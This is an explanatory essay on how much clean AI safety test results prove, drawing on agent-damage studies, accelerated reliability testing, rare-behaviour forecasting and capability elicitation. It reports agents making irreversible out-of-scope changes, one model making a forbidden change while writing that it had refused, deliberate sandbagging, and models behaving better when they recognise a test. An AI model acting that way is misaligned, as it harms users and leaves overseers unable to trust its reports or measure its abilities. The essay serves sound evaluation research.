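In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note that adaptive audits often cover only 10 to 50 cases, and that auditors use earlier results to decide what to test next and when to stop. Standard statistical methods assume that auditors don't do this. The paper proposes a testing framework for such audits.

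### Agents that cause damage on some runs

Testers can also go wrong by running each task only once. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, August 2026) reports 2,128 runs of nine models on 20 simulated office tasks in customer service and IT support. The models acted as agents, which could take actions such as changing records. Each run began with a fresh database, and afterwards a program compared the database with its starting state. Khurdi counted a run as damaging if the agent made an irreversible change outside the scope of its task.

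On a task that required the agent to stop until a board had approved a change, Llama 3.3 70B did damage in 12 of 16 runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, did damage in 5 of 32. No model did damage in every run of any task.

An audit with only one run will therefore often miss the problem. Across the 13 model-task pairs where damage occurred, a single run had an average 80% chance of showing no damage. Khurdi had also used those models while developing the tasks. On models held back until the end, the figure was 57.5%, but it came from only five pairs, fewer than the minimum of eight Khurdi had set in advance. For a pair like Opus 4.6 on the approval task, an auditor would need about 18 runs to bring the chance of missing the damage below 5%.

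Khurdi's conclusion that testing agents on tasks before release can't certify them seems too strong. It's right about audits with one run per task, but just 18 runs would probably have caught damage at the rate Opus 4.6 showed. Damage that happens once in 10,000 runs is harder to catch, and the study was too small to examine it. Khurdi also designed the tasks to make damage fairly frequent but not certain, and accepts that the results don't show how common such tasks are in real work.

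### Telling safe models from unsafe ones

A clean result can serve a different purpose from bounding a rate. A tester may have two descriptions of a model in mind, unsafe and acceptable, and want to know which one fits. Kaur writes q1 for the chance that a test procedure elicits harm from an unsafe model, and q0 for the chance that it elicits harm from an acceptable one. After n independent clean repetitions, the likelihood ratio is

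[(1 − q1)/(1 − q0)]^n

The tester multiplies the prior odds that the model is unsafe by this number to get the new odds.

Suppose a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A clean campaign, one that finds no failures, is then one ninth as likely with an unsafe model as with an acceptable one (0.1/0.9). If the tester began with even odds, a clean campaign lowers the probability that the model is unsafe from 50% to 10%. A second, independent clean campaign lowers it to about 1%.

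A fixed benchmark usually separates unsafe models from acceptable ones much less sharply. If an unsafe model gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable model does so for 1 in 2,000, a clean run on 520 prompts lowers the probability that the model is unsafe only from 50% to about 44%. Matching the single campaign would take roughly 4,400 clean prompts.

Now suppose the campaign succeeds 90% of the time against both kinds of model. The ratio is 0.1/0.1 = 1, so a clean result doesn't change the odds. A high attack success rate therefore doesn't make a test informative unless the attacks succeed less often against acceptable models.

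Kaur uses the term *evidential ceiling* for the largest factor by which one result can change the odds under a fixed testing budget. It is a limit on the evidence a test can provide, not on the risk. For example, suppose a developer can run 100,000 independent prompts and wants to know whether the harm rate is p or half of p. A result with no failures can halve the odds of the higher rate only if p is above about 1.4 in 100,000. For rarer harms, Kaur recommends that developers stop enlarging benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

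The work is a preprint by a single author at APIsec Research Labs, a security company's laboratory. Kaur calls its mathematics elementary, and readers can check it by hand. The inputs are harder to trust, because the 0.9 and 0.1 are illustrations and Kaur doesn't measure q1 or q0 for any real procedure.

The case where both are 0.9 is consistent with the argument from worst-case tests, in which a pass on a test that nearly every model fails is especially reassuring. Suppose a model gets through 20 independent campaigns of this kind. The upper bound on the campaigns' success rate is then 14%, and if dominance holds, attackers will succeed no more often than that in actual use. Kaur's ratio is still exactly 1, because it only compares the two descriptions with each other. But under either description, the chance of 20 clean campaigns was 1 in 10^20, so the tester should conclude that neither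 fits this model.

The bound is the right tool for estimating how often attackers will succeed, but the ratio is more useful for questions the campaigns don't measure directly, such as whether a model has a hidden aim. If models with and without the aim give in to the campaigns equally often, campaigns with no successful attacks are no evidence about whether a model has it.

### Why a clean result needs a positive control

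The rule of three assumes that testers notice every failure. If they notice only a share s of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after n trials with no observed failures is about 3/(s × n) instead of 3/n. For example, a grader that misses half of all failures doubles the bound.

Khurdi's study shows how low that share can be. On the approval task, the three held-back models did damage in 20 runs. The simulated office's checker marked 18 of these as successes because it covered only the parts of the database that the task was about, and the agents had changed other parts. With a checker that detects one failure in ten, 520 clean trials support a ceiling of about 6% on the failure rate. Reading the transcripts wouldn't always have helped, because in 12 runs Llama 3.3 70B made the forbidden change and wrote that it had refused.

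Testers usually estimate s, or q1, by running the procedure on a positive control, a model they know has the fault. If they catch the fault in 18 of 20 attempts, they can estimate q1 at roughly 0.9. *SteerCheck* (2026), which audits a method of changing a model's behavior by altering its internal activity, calls a negative audit "uninterpretable" until a positive control has shown that a pass is possible.

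Testers also have to check that the control shows the tendency it was trained to have. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 models from AuditBench, a collection of models trained to have hidden tendencies. Only seven qualified by showing their tendency on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. If a tester had found nothing in one of the other six, they might have wrongly blamed the method.

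Estimating q0 requires the opposite kind of control, a harmless model that looks suspicious. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) includes one called Baobab. Like one of the study's sandbagging models, it overuses double negatives and repeats the options in multiple-choice questions, but it doesn't sandbag. Testers who accuse Baobab are reacting to those habits.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how hard it can be to interpret a test with no failures. The team placed four models from Anthropic and OpenAI in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research. They found no sabotage. Their automated grader flagged some runs, but people reviewed a sample of these and found only false alarms. Without a confirmed case of sabotage, the team found it difficult to tune the grader, so they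 relied on human review. They also acknowledge that a model inclined to sabotage might wait until it was confident it wouldn't be caught.

Adding a model trained to sabotage as a control would have given them an estimate of q1, though it might have been too high, since success at catching a deliberately trained model may not carry over to other models. Redwood Research notes that in one recent exercise the auditors missed even the trained model. Kaur points out that if the model under test behaves better when it recognizes a test and the control doesn't, the control will make the procedure look more sensitive than it is, and the clean result will be given too much weight.

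## Converting accelerated results to normal use

The schedule for a communications satellite may leave only eight months to test components that have to work for 10 or 15 years. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) uses this example to explain why manufacturers need accelerated tests. Engineers can raise the temperature or voltage to get failures within eight months, but they then have to work out what the results mean for a component in orbit.

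### Why an estimate needs more than a ceiling

Suppose an engineer runs 100 electronic parts in an oven at 125 °C for 1,000 hours, about six weeks, and none fails. By the rule of three, at most about 3% of such parts would fail within 1,000 hours at that temperature. In normal use, the parts will run at 55 °C.

If the engineer knows only that heat never makes a part last longer (the dominance premise), the engineer can conclude that at most 3% of parts will fail in their first 1,000 hours of use. But a customer who wants the part to last five years, or about 44,000 hours, learns very little from this ceiling.

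To say anything about five years, the engineer has to know how much faster the parts age in the oven. The *acceleration factor*, AF, is the number of hours of normal use that one hour of testing stands for:

share failing within t hours in the test = share failing within AF × t hours in use

Knowing the direction in which heat acts establishes that AF is at least 1. The customer needs it to be at least 44.

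The acceleration factor (AF) is sometimes easy to find. Escobar and Meeker describe a washing machine bearing with a median life of 12 years at eight loads a week. If a laboratory runs 112 loads a week, AF is 112/8 = 14, and the median life falls to about ten months. This assumes that a bearing wears out after a certain number of loads, however quickly they are run. The assumption would fail for a toaster that had no time to cool between slices. It also fails for some copying machine parts, which last for more copies when the machine prints faster. A high-speed test of 100,000 copies would then be milder than 100,000 copies in an office, so even the ceiling would be wrong.

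### The Arrhenius acceleration factor

For heat, engineers mostly use a relationship that the chemist Svante Arrhenius found in the late 1800s between temperature and the speed of a chemical reaction. It gives

AF = exp[Ea × (11,605/T_use − 11,605/T_test)]

where exp means e raised to the power in brackets, and the temperatures are in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273.15). Ea is the *activation energy*, measured in electronvolts (eV). The higher it is, the more strongly heat speeds up the reaction. The number 11,605 comes from a physical constant and makes the units match.

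For the parts in the oven, 11,605/328.15 is 35.36 and 11,605/398.15 is 29.15, a difference of about 6.22. If the activation energy is 0.7 eV, the exponent is 0.7 × 6.22 = 4.35, and AF is about 78. The same test means something very different at other activation energies:

| Activation energy | Acceleration factor | Normal use that 1,000 test hours stand for |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 eV | 12 | 12,000 hours (1.4 years) |
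| 0.5 eV | 22 | 22,000 hours (2.6 years) |
| 0.6 eV | 42 | 42,000 hours (4.8 years) |
| 0.7 eV | 78 | 78,000 hours (8.9 years) |

The five-year promise holds only if the activation energy is above about 0.61 eV, and a test at one temperature with no failures cannot show whether it is. The range in the table is realistic. Escobar and Meeker discuss a glued power component for which past experience put the activation energy between 0.4 and 0.6 eV. Testing it at 120 °C instead of 50 °C would speed up its aging by a factor of 13 to 46.

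Engineers can estimate the activation energy by testing at several temperatures. Suppose the typical part lasts 1,000 hours at 125 °C and 4,000 hours at 100 °C. The formula then gives an activation energy of 0.71 eV and a typical life of about 83,000 hours at 55 °C. If the parts at 100 °C had lasted only 3,000 hours, the prediction would be about 33,000 hours. A 25% drop in one measurement lowers the prediction by 60% because 55 °C is far below the test temperatures.

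Accelerated tests tend to produce the least data near normal conditions, where data matter most. In one study described by Escobar and Meeker, engineers wanted to know whether an electronic device would last 30,000 hours at 10 °C. At 80 °C, 14 of 15 devices failed, and at 40 °C, 10 of 100 did. None of the 30 devices at 10 °C failed, so the estimate for normal use came almost entirely from the hotter groups. Escobar and Meeker warn that accelerated tests typically give no useful sign of an error in the formula near normal conditions.

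The formula is also only an approximation for most products. It describes a simple one-step reaction, but a component may fail through several chemical steps, each with its own activation energy. Engineers hope that one slow step controls the whole process. Escobar and Meeker quote the reliability engineer R. A. Evans, who thought acceleration factors of 10 were not unreasonable but called much larger ones "figments of the imagination and lots of correct but irrelevant arithmetic." His objection would presumably apply to the factor of 78.

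A cautious engineer can use the lowest plausible activation energy. If it is certainly at least 0.4 eV, then 1,000 hours in the oven are equivalent to at least 12,000 hours of normal use. This again gives a ceiling on the failure rate, and a more useful one than before, but it requires some knowledge of how strongly heat accelerates failure.

### Failures that stress hides

A product can usually fail in more than one way, and stress may speed up some kinds of failure much more than others. Suppose a part has a chip with an activation energy of 0.7 eV and a seal with an activation energy of 0.4 eV. At 125 °C the chip lasts 1,000 hours and the seal would last 2,000, so every part in the oven fails because its chip burns out, and the engineer never sees a leak. Raising the temperature from 55 °C to 125 °C speeds up chip failure about 78 times but seal failure only about 12 times. The engineer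 therefore predicts a life of 78,000 hours at 55 °C, but the seal will leak after about 24,000 hours, which is less than three years.

Engineers call this a masked failure. It makes the estimate wrong, but the ceiling still holds because the part lasts longer at 55 °C than at 125 °C. Escobar and Meeker warn that if several kinds of failure are present and the analysis ignores this, the estimates may be seriously incorrect.

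Accelerated tests have been badly wrong in practice. *Reliability Data Analysis Experiences* (Meeker, 2016), a set of conference slides, describes a cheaper refrigerator compressor that General Electric designed in the 1980s. The company stopped accelerated testing after a year without a failure and had more than a million compressors in service by 1987. The first one failed after a year and a half, and virtually all of them would eventually have failed early. Replacing them cost over $450 million. An accelerated test also predicted that a new type of AT&T battery would last 70 years, but problems began in 1978, six years after the company introduced it. Meeker notes that the failure in such cases is usually unanticipated and that several mistakes tend to be involved, so masking may be only part of the explanation.

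Red-teaming can mask failures too. Testers who send a model only openly malicious requests will find the ones that get past its refusals, but they won't learn how often it gives a polite user the wrong dose of a medicine, which may be the first failure to appear in use.

### Failures that stress creates

Stress can also cause failures that would never happen in normal use. In a test of light-emitting diodes, engineers raised the temperature and the current together, and a new type of failure appeared at the harshest combination. When they included the results from that combination, they got physically impossible estimates of the diodes' life in normal use. Escobar and Meeker, who report the case, left those results out. They also cite a manufacturer that spent a lot of money removing a fault that only the test could have caused.

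Toxicologists have argued about a similar problem with cancer tests on animals. A chemical that gives cancer to one rat in 10,000 at ordinary doses would almost certainly go unnoticed in a group of 50 rats. Laboratories therefore use the *maximum tolerated dose*, roughly the highest dose the animals can live with for the length of the test. *Chemical carcinogenesis* (Ames and Gold, 1990) reports that about half of both the natural and the synthetic chemicals tested this way caused cancer in rodents.

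Ames and Gold doubt that half of all chemicals are dangerous at the doses people encounter. They propose that the high dose used in tests is itself partly responsible for the tumors. A nearly poisonous dose makes cells divide more often, and more division means more mutations, some of which lead to cancer. The National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) describes the same idea, that the tumors may be a secondary effect of long-term poisoning, which many substances can cause in large enough amounts.

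If this is right, dividing the dose by 1,000 may reduce the risk by much more than a factor of 1,000, because small doses don't poison the cells. A conversion that assumes risk is proportional to dose would then greatly exaggerate the danger. But the high proportion of positive results is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks, since laboratories may have chosen chemicals they already suspected. Ames and Gold claim only that the animal data are consistent with their mechanism.

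A failure created by stress makes the ceiling higher than it needs to be, but not false. The damage is to the estimate.

### Reliability claims from a few survivors

Some engineers try to skip the conversion. They expose a few units, often made before full production, to one very high stress. If all or nearly all survive, the engineers claim to have demonstrated a certain reliability in normal use. Thomas (2015) questions this practice in *A Statistical Perspective on Highly Accelerated Testing*, a report from Sandia National Laboratories. The claim assumes that the engineers know how the probability of failure depends on the stress, and Thomas examines what they can conclude when they don't.

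Suppose five shelves survive a load of 200 kg, and the maker wants to say that at most 1% would snap under 50 kg. With only five trials, the 95% upper bound on the rate of snapping at 200 kg is 45%. Shelves are no more likely to snap under 50 kg than under 200 kg, so 45% is also an upper bound at 50 kg. To get from 45% to 1%, the maker needs to know how much the shelves vary in strength.

If the shelves' strengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 68 kg or less, the claim of 1% is correct. With a standard deviation of 100 kg, as many as 5% of shelves could snap under 50 kg. The maker can't tell which is the case from the five survivors, because they show only that each was stronger than 200 kg. The maker would learn much more by loading some shelves until they break.

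Highly accelerated life testing, which is used to find weak points, is a poor basis for such claims too. Meeker, Sarakakis and Gerokostopoulos (2013) list predicting a product's life from such a test as a pitfall, along with extreme extrapolation. Escobar and Meeker point out that engineers use the results to change the design or the manufacturing process, so customers receive a different product from the one tested. The same problem arises when a developer retrains a model after a red-team exercise.

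### Oversampling hard cases

Testers can also keep the stress level unchanged and include a much larger share of hard cases than the product will meet in use. If they know how often each kind of case occurs in use, they can correct for this afterwards by weighting each failure by w/q, where w is that kind of case's share of real use and q is its share of the test.

Researchers on automated vehicles use this approach because crashes are so rare per mile. Zhao and colleagues applied it to simulated driving, as did Feng and colleagues in a 2023 article in *Nature*. Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously close in one of every 10,000 encounters on real roads. The testers simulate 10,000 encounters and make half of them dangerous cut-ins:

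| | Share of real encounters (w) | Share of test (q) | Weight (w/q) | Crashes in test | Weighted crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous cut-ins | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.0002 | 50 | 0.01 |
| Ordinary encounters | 0.9999 | 0.5 | about 2 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted total is 0.01 crashes in 10,000 encounters, or one crash per million encounters. Without oversampling, the testers would have needed about 50 million encounters to see 50 crashes, so it made the test about 5,000 times shorter.

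The estimate is proportional to the assumed frequency of dangerous cut-ins, so if they happen three times as often as assumed, crashes will too. The simulated cut-ins also have to resemble real ones, including the worst of them.

The other row of the table has a less obvious weakness. The 5,000 ordinary encounters produced no crashes, but by the rule of three their crash rate could still be as high as 600 per million, far above the one per million the testers wanted to report. A single crash in an ordinary encounter would have raised their estimate from 1 to about 200 per million. Oversampling hard cases therefore gives a good estimate of the risk from those cases, but the testers need some other reason to think the rest are safe. Vehicle testers can sometimes rely on physics, since a car can't hit another car that is a mile away.

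The developer of a language model can count how often users ask about certain subjects and oversample the dangerous ones in testing. But past traffic may be a poor guide to what new users will ask, especially if some of them are looking for weaknesses. And while a driving test can skip moments when the nearest car is a mile away, a test of a language model can't safely skip requests that look ordinary, because the model can give a harmful answer to one of them.

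### What language models offer in place of a physical law

Language models have no known equivalent of the Arrhenius formula, an equation that would convert the failure rate under a skilled attack into the failure rate with ordinary users. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study done largely at Anthropic, instead uses a statistical regularity to forecast how bad the worst of many queries will be from the worst of a few.

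A model can answer the same query differently each time. A query that gets a refusal 9,999 times may get dangerous instructions the next time. A query's *elicitation probability* is the chance that it produces the behavior being tested for. Sampling one answer per query shows only whether the behavior appeared in that answer, so a tester needs to measure the elicitation probability to see how close each query came to producing it.

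The National Research Council describes a similar method called *accelerated degradation testing*. Engineers measure how far a component's electrical resistance has drifted and predict when it will cross the limit, rather than waiting for the component to fail. This can provide more information from the same number of components, but engineers must then validate the model that links drift to failure.

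The method has four steps:

1. Take a few hundred or a thousand queries and measure the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least that high. Fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to a share of one in 100,000, say, to forecast the elicitation probability of the worst query in 100,000.

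The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. For one type, the Gumbel distribution, the plot in step three becomes a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues give an intuitive argument for expecting this type, based on how language models improve with more training, and check the forecasts against data.

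To see what the line implies, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries the worst one has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, and the tenth worst has a probability of 1 in a million. The natural logarithms of these numbers are −9.2 and −13.8. Moving from the worst of 100 queries to the worst of 1,000 has therefore multiplied the logarithm by two thirds, and on a straight line every further tenfold increase does the same:

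| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 15 (forecast) |

A tester who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

### How accurate the forecasts were

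Jones and colleagues first tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A helpful-only model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. In most experiments, the behavior was writing one particular harmful sentence, because the probability of a given sentence can be calculated without sampling answers. They made forecasts from between 100 and 1,000 queries and compared them with the actual worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

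For misuse, 86% of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the scores instead of the highest ten, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten, or a factor of about 250.

Some forecasts missed by far more than the average error. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 3,000. About a third of all the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction. The forecast therefore can't serve as a ceiling, at least without a large margin. The method doesn't yet provide the measure of uncertainty needed to calculate that margin.

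Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one answer in a deployment contains the harmful sentence. They calculated it with the earlier formula, 1 − (1 − p)^N, but with a different p for each query. With 1,000 test queries and simulated deployments of up to 500,000, their forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 powers of ten. They found that this chance can be high even when no single query is likely to produce the sentence.

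Results were better in a smaller experiment that is closer to real misuse. The team sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked whether each answer contained a key term from the dangerous instructions. The average error in the predicted probability for the worst query was 0.17 powers of ten, a factor of about 1.5. The team also predicted correctly, in 75% of cases, whether any query would get the key term in more than half of its answers.

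In another set of experiments, which involved no attacker, the team had a model write 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions a business gives a model) for jobs in fields such as sales and medicine. They measured how often each prompt led the model to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions. The forecasts had an average error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error was 0.14 when no prompt in the test had made the bad answer the more likely one, which is when a developer would most need a forecast. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect how it acts in more open situations.

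### How far the line can go

A real deployment is much larger than any of these. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, because checking them at billions of queries would be too expensive. They argue that reaching billions "only requires slightly more extrapolation" on the graph.

That seems optimistic. The ten worst queries in 1,000 cover shares from one in 100 to one in 1,000, a single factor of ten. Reaching one in a billion means extending the line by six more factors of ten. In the example above, the line implies that about one query in 2.4 billion would produce the harmful output at least half the time. If the tenth-worst query had a probability of 1 in 4.6 million instead of 1 in a million, the line would be steeper and the forecast would be about one query in 120 million, or 20 times as many. Jones and colleagues accept that a forecast based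 on ten queries is sensitive to which ones happen to be in the test.

The line can also miss a masked failure. Suppose one user in a million writes in a rare dialect in which the model hardly ever refuses. A test of 1,000 queries will probably contain nothing in that dialect, so the ten highest scores will come from other queries, and the line through them will not reflect the problem. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set might be too small to capture the extreme cases. The National Research Council notes a similar limit on degradation testing, because some components show no drift before they suddenly fail. A password-locked model would behave like this if its elicitation probability were practically zero for every query without the password.

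The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same source as the queries in deployment. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing the test queries from past traffic or a small trial release, but they studied only attackers who don't adapt, and real attackers change their queries in response to the model's answers. The model's behavior may also change if it recognizes that it is being tested.

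The main alternative is to search for the failure directly, by optimizing the prompt or retraining the model until the behavior appears. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search can find failures too rare to come up in practice, and can miss real ones if it covers the wrong area. These match the created and masked failures of accelerated testing. A developer who uses both methods can at least see whether they disagree. If a search quickly finds a dangerous prompt where the line predicted almost no risk, the next step is to work out whether any real user would write something like it.

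## Elicitation: making a capability test a worst case

A test for a dangerous ability can find only what the tester's methods bring out. A model that can break into a server may still score zero on a hacking test because it refuses, has no command line, runs out of time, or isn't trying. If something in deployment removes the obstacle, the model will do better in use than it did in the test, and dominance fails. Testers use elicitation to remove as many of these obstacles as they can before the test.

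### What the tester has to outdo

Joshua Clymer distinguishes two purposes of elicitation in the Redwood Research essay on the subject. *Human-bounding elicitation* puts an upper limit on what a human adversary could achieve by retraining the model, building software around it or prompting it cleverly. *Generalization-bounding elicitation* puts an upper limit on what the model might do if something in deployment "unlocks" dangerous behavior. For example, a model might perform below its ability on an invented company's code but at full ability on a real company's code.

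To judge the first kind, the tester compares the red team's skills and working hours with the adversary's. Clymer considers this relatively straightforward as long as the model and its surroundings stay fixed. For the second kind, the tester needs a reason to believe that the model performed at its full ability.

Both kinds use the same techniques, so it's easy to do the first job and assume that the second is done too.

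### Better prompts and better tools

The mildest method is to ask a helpful-only model to do the task, in a well-written prompt. This gets rid of open refusals, but a different prompt might have worked better. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) considers only reasonable prompts, meaning ones that don't themselves supply the skill. A reasonable prompt can ask a model to imitate a professional translator but can't include a French–English dictionary. Small details can matter. The paper cites a finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

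A model that has stopped refusing may still not try to do well on a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, one team trained models to underperform, and another team then trained those models to answer harmful requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, but scores on most tests went down instead of recovering. Earlier studies had more success with this method, often using training examples much closer to the tests.

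With tools and *scaffolding* (software that lets a model plan, run commands and read the results), a model can do things it can't do by writing text alone, such as probe a server. But they also add new ways to fail. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) reports that mistakes in using tools account for more than half of the failed tasks in many tests of agents. In one test, the task instructions were to abstain, while the scaffolding's instructions were to return as much as possible. The paper also cites an analysis by the research organization Epoch, in which better scaffolding raised leading models' performance on a programming benchmark by as much as 20%.

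A tester who reads the logs can fix these faults and run the task again. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, warns that a tester who mistakes real failures for spurious ones can overestimate a model's capabilities. When the test is meant to set a ceiling on those capabilities, overestimating them is safer than underestimating them.

The British government's AI Security Institute says that elicitation can improve a model as much as multiplying its training computation by five to 20. But prompts and tools don't help a model that has too little time to finish or is deliberately underperforming.

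### More computation and more attempts

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. An attacker with money can buy those attempts, so a test that allows only one may greatly underestimate what the model can do in real use.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the AI Security Institute, measured how much difference this makes. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger budgets of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. They also let the models submit answers repeatedly. The average gains over the usual budgets were very uneven:

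| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Budget in the study | Average gain (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
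| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

To see whether a score had stopped rising, McFadyen and colleagues compared the score at the full budget with the score at half of it:

growth = [score at full budget − score at half budget] / log₁₀ 2

This gives the number of points the model would gain from ten times the budget if it kept improving at the same rate. For example, if a model goes from 40% at 25 million tokens to 43% at 50 million, its growth is 3/0.301, or about ten points. They treated anything under one point as nearly flat. On a set of 71 hacking puzzles, all ten models they examined were still above one point at 50 million tokens. Those scores are therefore lower bounds on what the models can do, even though the budget was very large by normal standards.

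A flat curve is better evidence of a ceiling, but only for one way of using the budget. McFadyen and colleagues caution that weak growth is specific to their set-up and doesn't rule out larger gains with other tools or scaffolding. They deliberately used simple techniques to find a lower bound on what elicitation can achieve. They also found that newer models tended to do better at large budgets, so a budget that was adequate for last year's model may understate what this year's can do.

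On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting raised the share of questions that models eventually got right by 25 percentage points when they were told whether each answer was correct, but by only nine points when they weren't. Which condition a tester should use depends on whether an attacker would get that feedback. Someone breaking into a server knows at once when it has worked, but someone following a model's instructions for making a pathogen might not know for weeks which of ten answers was right. Counting the best of ten would then overstate the help they got, which is acceptable for a ceiling but makes it a loose one.

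More computation doesn't help with every task. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger budgets raised success on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, but that the runs that used the most computation didn't necessarily do best on a benchmark for defenders. Raising the budget from one million tokens to ten million also doesn't make it harder for a model to underperform deliberately.

### Training the model on the task

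In *supervised fine-tuning*, the tester trains the model on worked examples of the task, written by people or by another model. This can remove sandbagging, as well as habits that survive prompting, such as a reluctance to discuss explosives or a tendency to give up early. But it may not bring out skills that the examples don't show. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that fine-tuning also doesn't help testers estimate how much the model would gain from tools, so they have to combine it with the earlier methods.

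In *reinforcement learning*, the model makes many attempts, a grader scores them, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. OpenAI used this method for the malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss. The tester no longer needs anyone who can do the task well, only a reliable way to recognize success. But training can reward a good approach only after the model has tried it, so the method fails if the model never does, either because the task is too hard or because it avoids trying.

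### The case for prompting alone

Training a separate version of a model for every dangerous task takes a lot of work, so developers would like to rely on prompting one helpful-only model. Clymer sets out the argument they would need:

1. The developer has listed the ways in which the model might underperform when prompted.
2. Helpful-only training removes most of them.
3. The ones that remain are unlikely.

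For the first premise, Clymer lists sandbagging, an aversion to causing harm, and imitation of people, though he doesn't claim the list is complete. Imitation can arise because language models learn from human writing. A model asked to fool a detector that reads its internal activity may write what a person would say in reply instead of working out how to fool it.

The second premise depends on how many tasks a habit affects. A model with an aversion to harm will probably show it on many tasks, so training that includes a few dangerous ones should remove it. A sandbagging model might underperform only on the handful of tasks that matter most, and general training might never change how it performs on those.

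Ruling out sandbagging therefore depends on the third premise. Clymer suggests three kinds of evidence for it. The model may be unable to think of sandbagging as a strategy, its scores may follow the trend from smaller models, and it may do worse on hard problems and better on easy ones, as an honest model would. He thought the models of the time were barely on the edge of being able to reason about sandbagging. That is less reassuring now. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* cites studies in which leading models could adjust their performance to match weaker systems.

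The evidence from trends and patterns is also weakest where testers need it most. People will notice if a model that writes excellent software suddenly can't find a simple bug, but a low score on fooling a detector of its internal activity wouldn't look odd, because nobody knows how good a model ought to be at that.

### The case for fine-tuning

A developer who can't rule out sandbagging can try to train it away. In a simplified form, Clymer's argument for this also has three premises:

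1. If the model would sandbag on the test tasks, it would also sandbag on the training tasks.
2. The training signal penalizes underperformance.
3. Where the signal penalizes underperformance, training removes it.

The first premise is doubtful when there are few tasks. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on a random five and tests it on the other five. If the model sandbags on just one of the ten, there is a 50% chance that this task is in the test set and the model is never trained on it. Clymer gives collusion between models as an example of a task that a model might single out. With thousands of similar tasks the problem would mostly disappear, but dangerous tasks are hard to build.

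Developers may also deliberately make the training tasks different from the test tasks. Training a model directly on the dangerous task may teach it a new skill, in which case the score will overstate what the original model could do. Keeping the two sets apart avoids this, but makes it easier for a model to perform well on the training tasks and hold back on the test tasks. Even when the tasks are identical, the model continues someone else's writing during fine-tuning and its own during the test. Clymer suggests mixing passages by humans and by the model so that it can't distinguish the two.

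The second premise fails if the people who write the examples are worse at the task than the model. The model can then copy the examples perfectly, earn full marks and still be underperforming. Clymer thinks this may become a general problem only when models are far above human level, because a person can spend a week perfecting an action that a model takes in five minutes. But models may already have particular advantages over people, and they work differently. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, model agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did, so training them to work like the experts might make them worse.

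Reinforcement learning doesn't need expert examples, but human graders still have to recognize good work, and the model still has to try good strategies. Clymer proposes that people suggest strategies, check that the model carries them out competently, and step in when its performance is suspiciously poor.

His third premise is plausible because "don't sandbag" is a simple change, and training on very few examples can remove refusals. It is weaker when sandbagging is rare. If a model underperforms on one training task in 1,000, correcting this barely improves its average score, so training may not correct it. That would matter a great deal if that task were the dangerous one. A model might also learn over a month of work on a single project, in ways that no one has managed to train directly, and training would then be a poor way to elicit the ability.

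### Testing elicitation on models with hidden skills

Researchers can check some of these premises with password-locked models. For programming, Greenblatt and colleagues locked a seven-billion-parameter model so that, without the password, it imitated a much weaker one-billion-parameter model. Its score with the password showed how much capability there was to recover through elicitation.

Supervised fine-tuning worked very well with good examples. On tasks that required long answers, such as writing programs, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because each contains so little information. Training on one subject also tended to restore performance on the others, in some cases even when each had its own password. Examples from outside the locked subjects were much less effective.

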